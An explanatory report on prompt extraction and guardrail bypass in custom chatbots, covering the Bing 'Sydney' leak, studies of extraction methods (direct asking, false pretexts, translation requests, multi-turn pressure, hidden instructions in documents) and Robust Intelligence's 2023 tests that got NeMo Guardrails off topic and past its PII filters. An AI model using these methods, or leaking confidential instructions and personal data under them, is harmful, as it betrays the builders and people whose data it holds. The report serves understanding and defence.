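# Prompt extraction and guardrail bypass in custom chatbots: NeMo Guardrails, custom GPTs and the defences tried since

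## What is a custom chatbot, and what in it is meant to stay hidden?

A custom chatbot is a general-purpose language model that a company or an individual has set up for one job, such as answering a shop's customers or drilling students in chemistry. Builders rarely train the model themselves. They take one from OpenAI, Google or another developer and add written instructions, documents and connections to other software, much of which they intend to keep hidden from users. Since 2022, however, people with no special access have got chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions or private files, or to give answers that the instructions ruled out, by typing requests into the chat box.

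### The parts

The system prompt is the only part besides the model that nearly every custom chatbot has. It consists of hidden instructions that the builder places before the user's messages. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes system prompts in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as application-specific instructions that typically come before all other input and may be trusted more than the rest. The builder writes them in ordinary prose, describing who the chatbot is supposed to be, how it should talk and what it should refuse.

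Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a user configures without writing code. The builder can upload up to 20 knowledge files, which are documents that the chatbot can draw on in its answers. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* advises builders to put rules and tone in the instructions and to use the files only for reference material. The builder can also switch on tools, including web search, image generation and a code interpreter, which lets the chatbot run programs and handle files during a conversation. "Actions" connect the chatbot to an outside system, such as a booking service, through an interface that the builder defines.

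OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. According to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*, personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for existing ones in Enterprise workspaces is December 11, 2026. OpenAI is moving builders to plugins, which, much like custom GPTs, bundle reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

A company with its own programmers will usually connect a model directly to its website instead of using the ready-made product. It may then replace the handful of uploaded files with a searchable database and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate search system finds passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model. The company can also add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that limit what goes into it or comes out of it. Some guardrails are lists of banned words, and others are guard models, which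 are separate models that classify messages as allowed or not. NeMo Guardrails, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a toolkit for adding such checks.

OpenAI's list of what a custom GPT can contain does not include guardrails supplied by the builder. A builder who wants to protect a custom GPT's contents can therefore do little except add a defensive prompt, a passage in the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal its instructions or files.

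### What the model reads

A model's context window is all the text it reads when it writes a reply. The model keeps no memory of the conversation between messages, so the software around it has to reassemble this text for every reply.

Suppose an online shop sells garden tools and runs an assistant on its website. In the system prompt, the shop allows the assistant to take 15 percent off for a customer who has found a lower price elsewhere, but instructs it never to bring the offer up. The shop has also given the assistant two documents, a list of suppliers with wholesale prices and a repair manual licensed from a publisher. The assistant can use a tool to look up orders.

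A customer writes that the shears in order 4417 arrived blunt, and asks what to do. The software puts the system prompt at the top, adds a description of the lookup tool, and then adds the conversation so far. It searches the documents for passages about shears. The search turns up a page on sharpening from the manual. It also turns up the row of the supplier list that gives the wholesale price of those shears, since the search matches topics and takes no account of who may see the result. The model's first output is a request to look up order 4417. The software runs the lookup and pastes the record in below everything else, and the model then writes its answer with all of this in front of it:

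| Text in the context window | Where it came from | What kind of material it is |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's role, its tone and the discount rule | The system prompt | Instructions |
| The lookup tool's name, what it needs and what it returns | The shop's programmers | Instructions |
| The customer's messages and the earlier replies | The conversation | Nothing hidden |
| A row of the supplier list | A search of the documents | Confidential data |
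| A page of the repair manual | A search of the documents | Protected content |
| The name, address and delivery status for order 4417 | The lookup tool | Confidential data |

The customer asked an innocent question, but the chatbot's context now contains a wholesale price a few lines above the reply. NIST describes the same layout for a financial assistant, where the system prompt, the conversation and the retrieved documents all go into one context.

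The shop wants different things for each kind of material. The model can follow the instructions only if they are in its input. Most of them could appear on the website without hurting anybody. The discount rule is an exception, because once customers know about it, they will all say they have seen a lower price.

Confidential data does harm as soon as the wrong person reads any of it. The supplier list is a commercial secret that no customer's question requires, so the assistant arguably shouldn't have it. Order records are harder to withhold because the assistant needs them to do its job, yet they contain personally identifiable information (PII), data that identifies a person. The customer in the example is entitled to see the record for order 4417. But if the lookup tool returns any order whose number the model passes to it, the same customer can ask about order 4418 and see a stranger's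 address.

For protected content such as the repair manual, the problem is how much a user extracts. The shop bought the licence so that customers could get the page on sharpening, but the publisher would object if someone copied the whole book, whether all at once or one page at a time.

Security people have adopted this wider view of what there is to hide. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit, publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition added an entry for system prompt leakage. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the 2026 edition renamed this entry "hidden context exposure" to cover any text not intended for the user that an attacker can read back. In the shop's case, that would include the tool description and the supplier row.

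### Injection, extraction, jailbreak and bypass

Four terms for attacks on chatbots are common in this field. They mean different things, though they are often used interchangeably, and a single message can fit more than one.

Prompt injection is a method of writing input that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the builder's. A customer who words a message so that the shop assistant grants 40 percent off has carried out a prompt injection, even if they never saw the discount rule.

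In this report, prompt extraction means getting a chatbot to reveal all or part of its system prompt, by any method. NIST's definition is broader and also covers other information in the context that a user would not normally see, so it would include a customer obtaining the supplier list. Injection is a common method, but NIST points out that a user can sometimes obtain private text from the context simply by asking for it.

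A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its training or rules forbid. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, which the model's developer has trained it to refuse. This reveals none of the shop's secrets, but it means the chatbot on the shop's website has written a threat.

Guardrail bypass is getting a message or a reply past a check outside the model. If the shop filters out replies that contain a supplier's name, a customer who gets the names in a form the filter doesn't recognise has both extracted confidential data and bypassed a guardrail. The bypass is a failure of the filter, since the model may have leaked the names just as readily before the shop installed the filter.

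People disagree about the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that others kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, in which prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins a user's untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model. NIST separates the terms less strictly and gives the example of an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt.

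The distinction affects who can fix what. OpenAI or Google can train a model to refuse to write threatening letters, because nobody should get one. Neither company knows about the garden shop's discount rule, so the model has to get that rule, and the instruction to keep quiet about it, from the same text that contains the customer's attempt to get round it.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker is usually an ordinary user, who can send messages to the system and read its replies. NIST calls this query access. The attacker cannot inspect or change the model's internals and took no part in its training. In most cases, the attacker also does not know in advance what the system prompt contains or whether any guardrail is running.

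An attacker can try as often as the service allows, and because language models usually have some randomness in how they write, a request that failed a minute ago may work now. The builder may not know about these attempts. OpenAI does not let builders of custom GPTs view users' conversations with them, though a company that runs its own chatbot can keep logs.

A third party can also attack a chatbot through indirect prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or document and waiting for the chatbot to read them. The victim is then often the user, whose emails or files may be at risk. Custom chatbots with web search are vulnerable to this too, but when the secret belongs to the builder, the main threat is the user.

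The nonprofit OWASP (2026) again ranks prompt injection first in the latest edition of its list of LLM risks. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgment more than a count of losses, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

### From a named flaw to "Sydney"

Several people discovered the problem in 2022, when programmers were starting to build products on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on May 3 and received an acknowledgement within half an hour. Preamble made the report public on September 22. A Twitter user had suggested the term "prompt injection" in May, to little effect.

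The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022. Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode a GPT-3 translation prompt. A day later, on September 12, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security hole and should have a name. He based the name on SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as a command. Willison also got GPT-3 to repeat the prompt of a toy translator. He predicted that such leaks would matter commercially, since a startup's main asset might one day be a well-made prompt.

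Within the week, on September 15, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat its own instructions, which is prompt extraction. They also got it to post a threat to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work, which is prompt injection with no secret involved.

The first systematic measurements followed in November. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, attacked 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page with short handwritten inputs. They separated "goal hijacking", in which the attacker makes the model print text of the attacker's choice, from "prompt leaking", their name for prompt extraction. Their main results on the strongest GPT-3 model they tested were success rates of 58.6 percent for hijacking and 23.6 percent for leaking.

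Perez and Ribeiro's results depended heavily on how they worded the request. The least effective of their three leaking attacks worked 2.9 percent of the time, and the best worked eight times as often. A low score in a test like this may therefore only mean that the tester has not yet found effective wording. The strongest model was the easiest to hijack, while the smallest was hijacked in 13.8 percent of attempts. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are long obsolete and the prompts were public samples that nobody was trying to guard. Their observation that the attacks required malicious intent but very little skill has held up better.

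On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine. The next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, used prompt injection to obtain its system prompt, and another student, Marvin von Hagen, also obtained it on February 9. The prompt was a list of rules for a chatbot with the internal code name Sydney, including a rule not to disclose that name.

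This leak was relatively mild, since it exposed rules of conduct and a code name but no customer data. It did publicly show a defensive prompt failing, because the rule meant to protect the secret leaked along with it. The leak was also unusually well confirmed. A chatbot can invent plausible instructions as easily as it can repeat the real ones, and outsiders often can't tell the difference. But on February 14, Microsoft's director of communications confirmed that Liu's attack worked and that the rules were genuine.

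## Why can a chatbot be talked into revealing its instructions?

The model received Microsoft's rule against disclosing the name Sydney as text, just as it received Kevin Liu's request to see the rules. The rule could not block the request, because each could only make some replies more likely than others. On that occasion the request had the stronger effect.

### One sequence of tokens

The software around a chatbot turns everything in the context window into one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The language model uses this sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. This process never checks who is allowed to read what.

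The row does contain marks that show where each part begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes where they came from. Early language models only continued text, so a question might produce another question. Users got answers by laying out a prompt like a script, with a label for each speaker. Developers later replaced the labels with special marks that the software inserts and the user doesn't control. Over time the marks also came to show how much authority a passage has, with the system prompt ranking above the user and the user above a web page.

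The marks that separate a chatbot's instructions from a user's message are tokens, like the rest of the input. The model responds differently to the text they enclose only because it was trained to. Developers now train models specifically to rank instructions, which makes the right behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Ye and colleagues tested how much the marks affect a model's internal activity. They put identical passages of web text inside different marks and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which mark surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marks. The researchers then tried it on text whose style and mark disagreed, and found that style mattered far more. In four open models, text written like a user's message but marked as a tool's output scored 76 to 88 percent as user text and never more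 than 20 percent as tool output.

A passage also registered less as part of the system prompt the later it came in the input, and adding new system markers made no difference. Ye and colleagues propose that this is why long system prompts become less effective. Their measurements were on mid-sized models, so the largest commercial models may separate the parts of the input better.

The user's message also has an advantage because it comes last. Jawad and Brunel (2025) note in *PSM* that models tend to give more weight to text near the end of a long context and often follow the later of two conflicting instructions. They add that models treat a request for the system prompt as one more instruction to follow, and that developers train models above all to be helpful.

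Complying is also easy for the model, because people often use language models to repeat, summarise or translate text they provide. The garden shop's assistant has to reproduce parts of the repair manual to explain how to sharpen shears, and it can reproduce the discount rule further up in the same way. The shop wants the model to apply the rule whenever a customer mentions a lower price but never reveal it otherwise, which is harder than either quoting the rule or ignoring it.

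### The comparison with ordinary software

No code enforces the assistant's instruction to keep quiet about discounts. On the shop's ordinary website, by contrast, code compares the account on an order with the account of the person trying to open it. If they don't match, the person gets an error page, however the request is worded. A programmer can read and test this check.

Ordinary software sometimes mixes up instructions and text. The best-known case is SQL injection, and Willison named prompt injection after it. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a poorly secured website's search box may get back the whole customer table.

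Programmers can fix this completely with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database then treats the text only as a value to search for, whatever it contains.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web programmers to expect that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, or label the data more clearly, but these methods only add the distinction on top of the underlying technology. David C concludes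 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, and that builders should plan to limit the damage.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using special access that they don't have themselves. The shop's assistant fits this well, since it can read the supplier list and the customer can't.

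Another difference, especially important for prompt extraction, is that a chatbot's user is supposed to give instructions. Text typed into a search box is never meant as an instruction, so cleanly separating instructions from data solves the problem there. Even if a model could perfectly distinguish the shop's words from the customer's, it would still have to work out which of the customer's requests conflict with the shop's wishes. A request like "please summarise what you know about discounts" does not obviously do so.

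Models can still get better at resisting. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan. A lower rate of successful attacks doesn't contradict David C's argument, which is about guarantees. Ye and colleagues argue that today's models resist mainly by recognising known attacks, which would leave them exposed to new ones.

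### The kinds of attack

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. Each of 363 models from one online catalogue received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an explicit order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code and succeeded with 296 models. Another 17 were unusable for the test. The remaining 50, including the newest Claude and GPT models in the catalogue, did not reveal the code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, also from 2026, did.

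A successful attempt shows that a model followed a user's request over its instructions at least once. A model that resisted these attempts might still give in to others. The code was also meaningless, and models might protect a password or a patient's record better or worse than they protected the code.

The publicly known attacks fall into six kinds, though attackers often combine them.

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot what its instructions are. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that 33 of 41 commercially available models described their instructions after a single such request. Most descriptions were paraphrases, and for most models the researchers could check only that several answers agreed with each other.

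In a false pretext, the user invents a reason why the secrecy rule does not apply, such as being an auditor. For 18 of the models that Serpa and colleagues tested, the first attempt that worked was a false claim that part of the reply would stay hidden.

Users can also ask for the content in another form, such as a translation, a paraphrase or a new layout. Such requests produced 239 of the 296 successes in the same test, even though the system prompt expressly forbade revealing the code through translation. The figure overstates their advantage over other requests, because the researchers tried translation into French first and dropped each model once it had leaked. Still, it fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation of this kind of attack, that a model trained to refuse a request in its usual form may not refuse it in an unusual one. Any filter that looks for the exact text will also miss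 a reworded secret.

Gradual pressure spreads the attack over several messages, each building on the last. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, measured this on ten models that are now obsolete. They set up undefended assistants that answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine from two retrieved documents. A first message that combined an ordinary question with a request for the hidden text succeeded 17.7 percent of the time. A second message, which reproached the model for not complying and asked again, succeeded 86.2 percent of the time. For GPT-4, the success rate rose from 1.6 to 99.9 percent.

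In a smaller run, Agarwal and colleagues left out the reproach and simply repeated the request on the second turn. This worked 47.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.5 percent with the reproach. Some of the rise therefore came from asking twice, but a large part came from these models' tendency to give way when told they have made a mistake.

Indirect prompt injection works through instructions hidden in documents. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it. Ye and colleagues tested 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent upload a private file by hiding a command in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text inside the model, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most strongly.

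The last kind is inference from ordinary answers, where the model never states the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight proprietary models to protect a number, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks and trained a separate, small model to guess the number from the replies. It recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and complete four-digit numbers 82 percent of the time from Opus.

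Fairoze and colleagues propose that the secret leaks because a model told to protect a number avoids that number elsewhere, which leaves a detectable gap. On Opus, the attack recovered 64 percent of digits when the confidentiality policy was long and detailed, but did no better than guessing when the policy was a single terse line.

The attack could threaten a secret like the garden shop's 15 percent discount, which is a two-digit number, but only under demanding conditions. The attacker must know how long the secret is and train the guessing model in advance on many replies from the same chatbot model. The builder's instructions must also single out a particular value as confidential. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, revealed nothing useful about numbers of four digits or more. For now, asking the chatbot for its system prompt is a far easier way for most people to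 get it.

### Why trying again works

An attack on a chatbot may work once and fail the next time, whereas an SQL injection that works once will normally keep working until somebody fixes the program. This unpredictability favours the attacker, who needs only one success.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 percent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of getting the secret.

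| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Under this formula, if a defence cuts the chance of success per attempt from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the attacker needs about 512 attempts instead of 50 for the same 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That would discourage somebody typing by hand, but a script can easily send 512 messages. The attempts can also come from different people. If fifty customers each try once, one who succeeds can post the shop's discount rule online, where anyone can read it.

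Real attempts often depart from the formula, though, usually in the defender's favour. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated software through a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The formula would predict about 79 percent after eight attempts and near certainty after 200, but the actual figure after 200 was 78.6 percent.

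The most likely reason is that 17.8 percent is an average over easy and hard cases. If two out of ten chatbots leak every time and the other eight never do, 20 percent have leaked after the first attempt and still only 20 percent after the two-hundredth. When some chatbots leak more easily than others, putting their average success rate into the formula overstates how many will eventually leak.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that, averaged over many prompts, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrinks as a power law in the number of attempts. That is much slower than the exponential decline that the formula gives for a single target. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve for jailbreaks is a clean power law, but both papers derive its shape from differences between prompts.

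Repeated attempts also help little if they are all alike. Zheng and colleagues had an agent make the same kind of plain request to Claude Sonnet 4 and scored how closely its best result matched the real system prompt, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.80 after both three and ten attempts. An agent that chose between different kinds of attack based on what had worked so far improved from 0.76 to 0.89.

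*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an extreme case from its own jailbreak experiments, in which a hundred attempts sent the same text to a model with its randomness switched off and so amounted to little more than one attempt. A success rate "after 100 tries" is meaningful only if the tries were different.

Varying the attack also has limits. After the easier models had leaked, Serpa and colleagues held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with the models that had not, using a dozen families of attack, and got one more success. A 1 percent chance of success per conversation would have produced about 27.

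AI4I (2026), an institute in Turin, found a similar pattern when it tried to jailbreak three Anthropic models. Fixed disguises for harmful requests worked at most 0.2 percent of the time, across roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Most of the confirmed successes came from attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two rewrites or not at all. The tests concerned harmful content, so the rates may not apply to prompt extraction.

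But attempts that depend on each other can also help the attacker. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, the second message alone succeeded 86.2 percent of the time because it made use of the earlier refusal. If the two messages had been independent tries at 17.7 percent each, about 32 percent of conversations would have leaked by the end.

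## What did the 2023 tests of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails show?

A builder who cannot rely on the model to resist these attacks can add checks outside it. On April 25, 2023, NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit for writing such checks, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) reported that day. Within weeks, Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco security startup, got one of NVIDIA's example chatbots to go off topic. It also got personal data about made-up people past filters that its own testers had written with the toolkit. The press nonetheless reported that NVIDIA's software could be tricked into leaking private information.

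### How the toolkit works

NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the model. Its developers, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, describe in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) the three steps it uses to handle a message.

Suppose the garden shop wants its assistant to refuse questions about what the shop pays its suppliers. A programmer writes a few examples of such questions and gives them a short label, such as "ask about wholesale prices", which NVIDIA calls a canonical form. When a customer's message arrives, the toolkit finds the stored examples most similar to it and shows them to a language model, which writes a canonical form for the new message.

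The toolkit then looks for a flow that fits this canonical form. A flow is a short script for part of a conversation, written in Colang, a language NVIDIA designed as a mix of English and Python. The shop's flow could be as short as two lines, with the user asking about wholesale prices and the bot saying it cannot discuss them. If no flow fits, a language model determines the bot's next step.

In the last step, the model writes the reply. Here the flow calls for a refusal, so the customer gets a refusal.

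The flow is an ordinary rule that a programmer can read and test, but a language model selects which rule applies based on the customer's own words. If it mistakes a cleverly worded question about wholesale prices for one about discounts, the shop's rule is never applied. A topical rail, NVIDIA's name for this kind of check, therefore shares some of the weakness it is supposed to make up for. It is also slow, because the three steps need up to three language model calls, one after another. Rebedea and colleagues found that a guarded reply takes about three times as long as an unguarded one and costs about three times as much.

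The toolkit also has rails that run separate code on a message or a draft reply. The fact-checking rail uses a language model to check whether the passage that the chatbot retrieved supports its draft answer. A similar rail, for questions without documents, has the model answer several times and checks whether the answers agree. Two moderation rails rely on yes-or-no answers from a language model. The input rail checks whether the user's message would make a model break its rules, and the output rail checks whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless.

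These standard questions leave out much of what a builder might want to hide. Telling a customer the wholesale price of a pair of shears is legal, ethical and harmless, so the output rail's question gives no grounds for blocking it. The shop would have to rewrite that question or add its own rail.

### The jobs-report chatbot

NVIDIA supplied several example chatbots with the toolkit. One answered questions about a US jobs report from April 2023 and had topical rails to make it politely decline everything else. It ran on text-davinci-003, a now obsolete OpenAI model.

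Robust Intelligence tested this chatbot with version 0.1.0 of the toolkit and published the results on May 31 in *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023). The rails generally worked on simple questions. The testers then asked about health care, which the jobs report mentions several times, and moved further from the report's subject. By the end, the chatbot was answering questions about the *Back to the Future* films, a former US president, Quebec's health ministry and the Franco-Prussian War. The testers were applying the gradual pressure described in the previous section, but to a guardrail instead of a model's training.

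Robust Intelligence wrote that it eventually had "unfettered access to the LLM". That is hard to reconcile with its report, in the same post, that the chatbot still answered only factual questions once off its topic. The testers had in effect gained free answers to factual questions, at the expense of whoever paid for the chatbot. For most companies, that would be a nuisance. It would be more serious if the topical rail were the only thing keeping a chatbot from giving, say, medical advice.

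The testers also found that the chatbot behaved erratically. It kept following an instruction about wording from two questions earlier, and once it asked itself a question and answered it. It could behave very differently after a restart. By the end of one conversation, the rail was rejecting a valid question about the jobs report.

Robust Intelligence could not tell whether the rails or the model caused this, but the toolkit's design suggests a partial explanation. The prompt that produces the canonical form includes the conversation so far, so as a conversation drifts, the context used to judge the next message changes too. In addition, when a message fits no flow, a language model generates the next step. A programmer who has written flows about a jobs report probably has not written one about the Franco-Prussian War.

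The post shows that a patient user could bypass this chatbot's guardrails, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate, so it is unclear how often this would happen or how long it would take.

### The phone plans and the employee table

In a second post, Robust Intelligence described using the toolkit on its own data. The first experiment involved an invented phone company with 50 plans and required no attacker.

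The testers first gave the chatbot the plans as a table and used topical rails. None of the plan details in its answers came from the table. They then rewrote the table as ordinary sentences, which language models of the time could read more easily, and in the final version they used the fact-checking rail. The first three answers were nearly right. In the fourth, the chatbot offered a "plan 55" with 30 gigabytes of data a month for 69.99. The fact-checking rail let this answer through, although there was no plan 55, no plan included that much data, and every real plan cost less.

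Robust Intelligence reports that NVIDIA attributed the failure to the model's difficulty verifying many facts in a single query. This is a problem of accuracy, but a check for leaked secrets can fail in the same way if it asks a language model a single question about a long document.

The experiment that made the news used a table of invented employees. One column, headed "IIP", stood in for social security numbers. The testers chose an unfamiliar name so that they would be testing the guardrail and not whatever training the model had to protect real ones. NeMo Guardrails did not yet have a rail for detecting PII, so they wrote one and improved it twice:

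| Version of the detector | What it looked for in a reply | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| First | The word "IIP" | A reply with some characters changed |
| Second | Also nine-digit numbers in the format of an IIP | A number in another form, partly wrong |
| Third | Also any information about IIPs, in the judgment of a language model | The correct last four digits of one employee's number |

The second result is the weakest of the three. The first three digits belonged to a different employee, and the other six contained a mistake. The testers thought that further questions could correct such errors, but they did not show this. The third result matters more because American companies often confirm callers' identities by asking for the last four digits of their social security number, so four correct digits can be enough to do harm.

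Robust Intelligence's staff were new to the toolkit and warned that their detectors might not be the best it allowed. In particular, the prompt for the model-based check might have been badly worded. A specialist could surely have written a better detector than a search for one three-letter word.

Robust Intelligence's main argument applies regardless of how good the filters were. A model that rewrites text on request can put a number into more forms than anyone can list in advance, and the user can also ask for it in small pieces. Robust Intelligence therefore wanted guardrails to respond the same way to the same information in any form, which its own detectors failed to do. It also wanted them to keep working when users drift off topic over many messages, and NVIDIA's example chatbot failed to meet that requirement.

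The testers concluded that the chatbot should not have had access to the private data. They said the design broke a trust boundary, the line in a system beyond which data or requests must be checked before being trusted, and that no filter could fix this. They added that the toolkit's developers discouraged using rails this way.

### The press account and NVIDIA's reply

The Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) brought the story to a wider public. It reported that the testers got NVIDIA's system to release personally identifiable information from a database by telling it to swap the letter "I" with "J". The Decoder, an AI news site, was among those that repeated the detail.

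The article didn't mention that the employees were imaginary, or that the testers had written the PII filters because NVIDIA supplied none. A reader could easily conclude that NVIDIA had sold a safeguard for personal data and that it had failed, perhaps on real people's records.

The text of Robust Intelligence's posts does not mention the letter swap. The swap seems to have been used against the first detector, which looked only for the word "IIP". One post says that a request to rewrite characters defeated that version, and changing every "I" to a "J" would have removed the word from the reply. If so, the best-known result of the tests was the defeat of the crudest filter, and the more interesting failure of the model-based check went unreported.

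The newspaper's account also differs from the posts in smaller ways. It said the jobs-report chatbot discussed a Hollywood star's health, an example that isn't in the posts. It also called the product the "NeMo Framework", which is the name of NVIDIA's larger set of tools for building and running language models. It added that the testers needed only hours to overcome the restrictions once they used their own data.

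Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots that follow a developer's guidelines. He said the tests had identified further steps a company would need to take before using it with customers. Cohen would not say how many businesses were using the product, but said NVIDIA had received no other reports of it misbehaving. NVIDIA also told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the underlying causes.

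NVIDIA had already warned users that example chatbots like the one in the jobs-report test were unfinished. In its documentation, it explained that they were there to show how to build rails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and that developers should strengthen them before relying on them.

However, the warning was much less prominent in NVIDIA's publicity. Cohen wrote in the launch announcement, *Right on Track*, that the software came with all the code, examples and documentation businesses needed to add safety to their applications, and that virtually any software developer could use it. A company that read only the announcement could reasonably have expected the examples to be more robust than they were.

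Robust Intelligence had an interest in the outcome too, because it sold a rival product, the AI Firewall, and both posts end by offering a demonstration of it. According to the Financial Times, the company advised its clients to avoid NVIDIA's software, but the article did not mention the competing product. In the posts, however, the company called the toolkit impressive for such an early version and said it was moving in the right direction. Anyone could also download the jobs-report chatbot and try to repeat the first test.

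Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and used its technology to develop a service called AI Defense. NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* now lists AI Defense among the outside filters that developers can plug into NeMo Guardrails.

### What NVIDIA's own paper measured

The developers, including Rebedea and Cohen, published their own results in October 2023. To test the moderation rails, they took 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests from collections published by Anthropic. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo declined 93 percent of the harmful requests without any rails. With both moderation rails, the system blocked close to 99 percent of them and 2 percent of the helpful ones.

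On a sample this small, the improvement comes to about six requests. The rails made a much bigger difference to text-davinci-003, the model behind the jobs-report chatbot. Such checks help most when a model has little safety training of its own. On its own, text-davinci-003 blocked 24 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 87 percent with the input rail and 97 percent with both rails. With both rails, it also blocked 5 percent of the helpful requests, up from none without them.

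These requests were attempts to get harmful replies that a model's developer would want it to refuse. The results are little evidence about prompt extraction or about a builder's private data, which a rail with no information about the business may classify as harmless.

NVIDIA has published quite different numbers even for harmful requests. *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* describes a June 2023 test in which the rails, using a simple version of the checking prompt, blocked 70 percent of harmful requests with gpt-3.5-turbo and 80 percent with text-davinci-003. Both tests drew requests from the same collections, but the paper used only those that people had rated most harmful, while the documentation describes a random sample. This may explain part of the gap, and the wording of the check may explain some of the rest. Neither result will necessarily carry over to a new checking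 prompt.

The paper's other results help explain what went wrong in Robust Intelligence's tests. The fact-checking rail was right about 80 percent of the time when it compared one answer with one passage. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because half of the answers were false ones that the researchers had written to resemble the originals. The task was harder in Robust Intelligence's tests, where there were 50 phone plans to check against.

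Rebedea and colleagues tested the topical rails on 231 messages from bank customers, covering 77 intentions. At its best setting, text-davinci-003 gave the right canonical form for 82 percent of them. Gpt-3.5-turbo did so for 38 percent when its wording had to match exactly, and for 73 percent when the toolkit accepted a close match. If this first step fails on roughly one in five messages from customers who aren't trying to fool the system, an attacker should be able to find a message it fails on without a long search.

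The developers called their approach imperfect and advised against using the toolkit on its own where possible, especially for safety. They recommended combining it with a model that already has safety training, and testing the rails thoroughly before releasing a chatbot to the public.

### The toolkit since then

NeMo Guardrails has grown considerably but is still below version 1.0. The latest release listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.24.1. It now includes a catalogue of ready-made rails. Some still rely on a general language model's judgement, as in 2023, but developers can also use guard models that NVIDIA trained for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. An optional newer engine reduces the delay by running such checks in parallel.

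The toolkit also has the PII detectors that were missing in 2023. According to NVIDIA's *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Library*, developers can choose from several, including one from Microsoft. The detectors can check the user's message, the model's reply or the documents that the chatbot retrieves, and developers can either block the text or mask the sensitive parts. Masking retrieved documents improves on the filters in the employee-table test because the model never receives the masked number and so cannot rewrite it. The detector still has to recognise the number, and an unusual identifier like the testers' "IIP" may need a custom rule.

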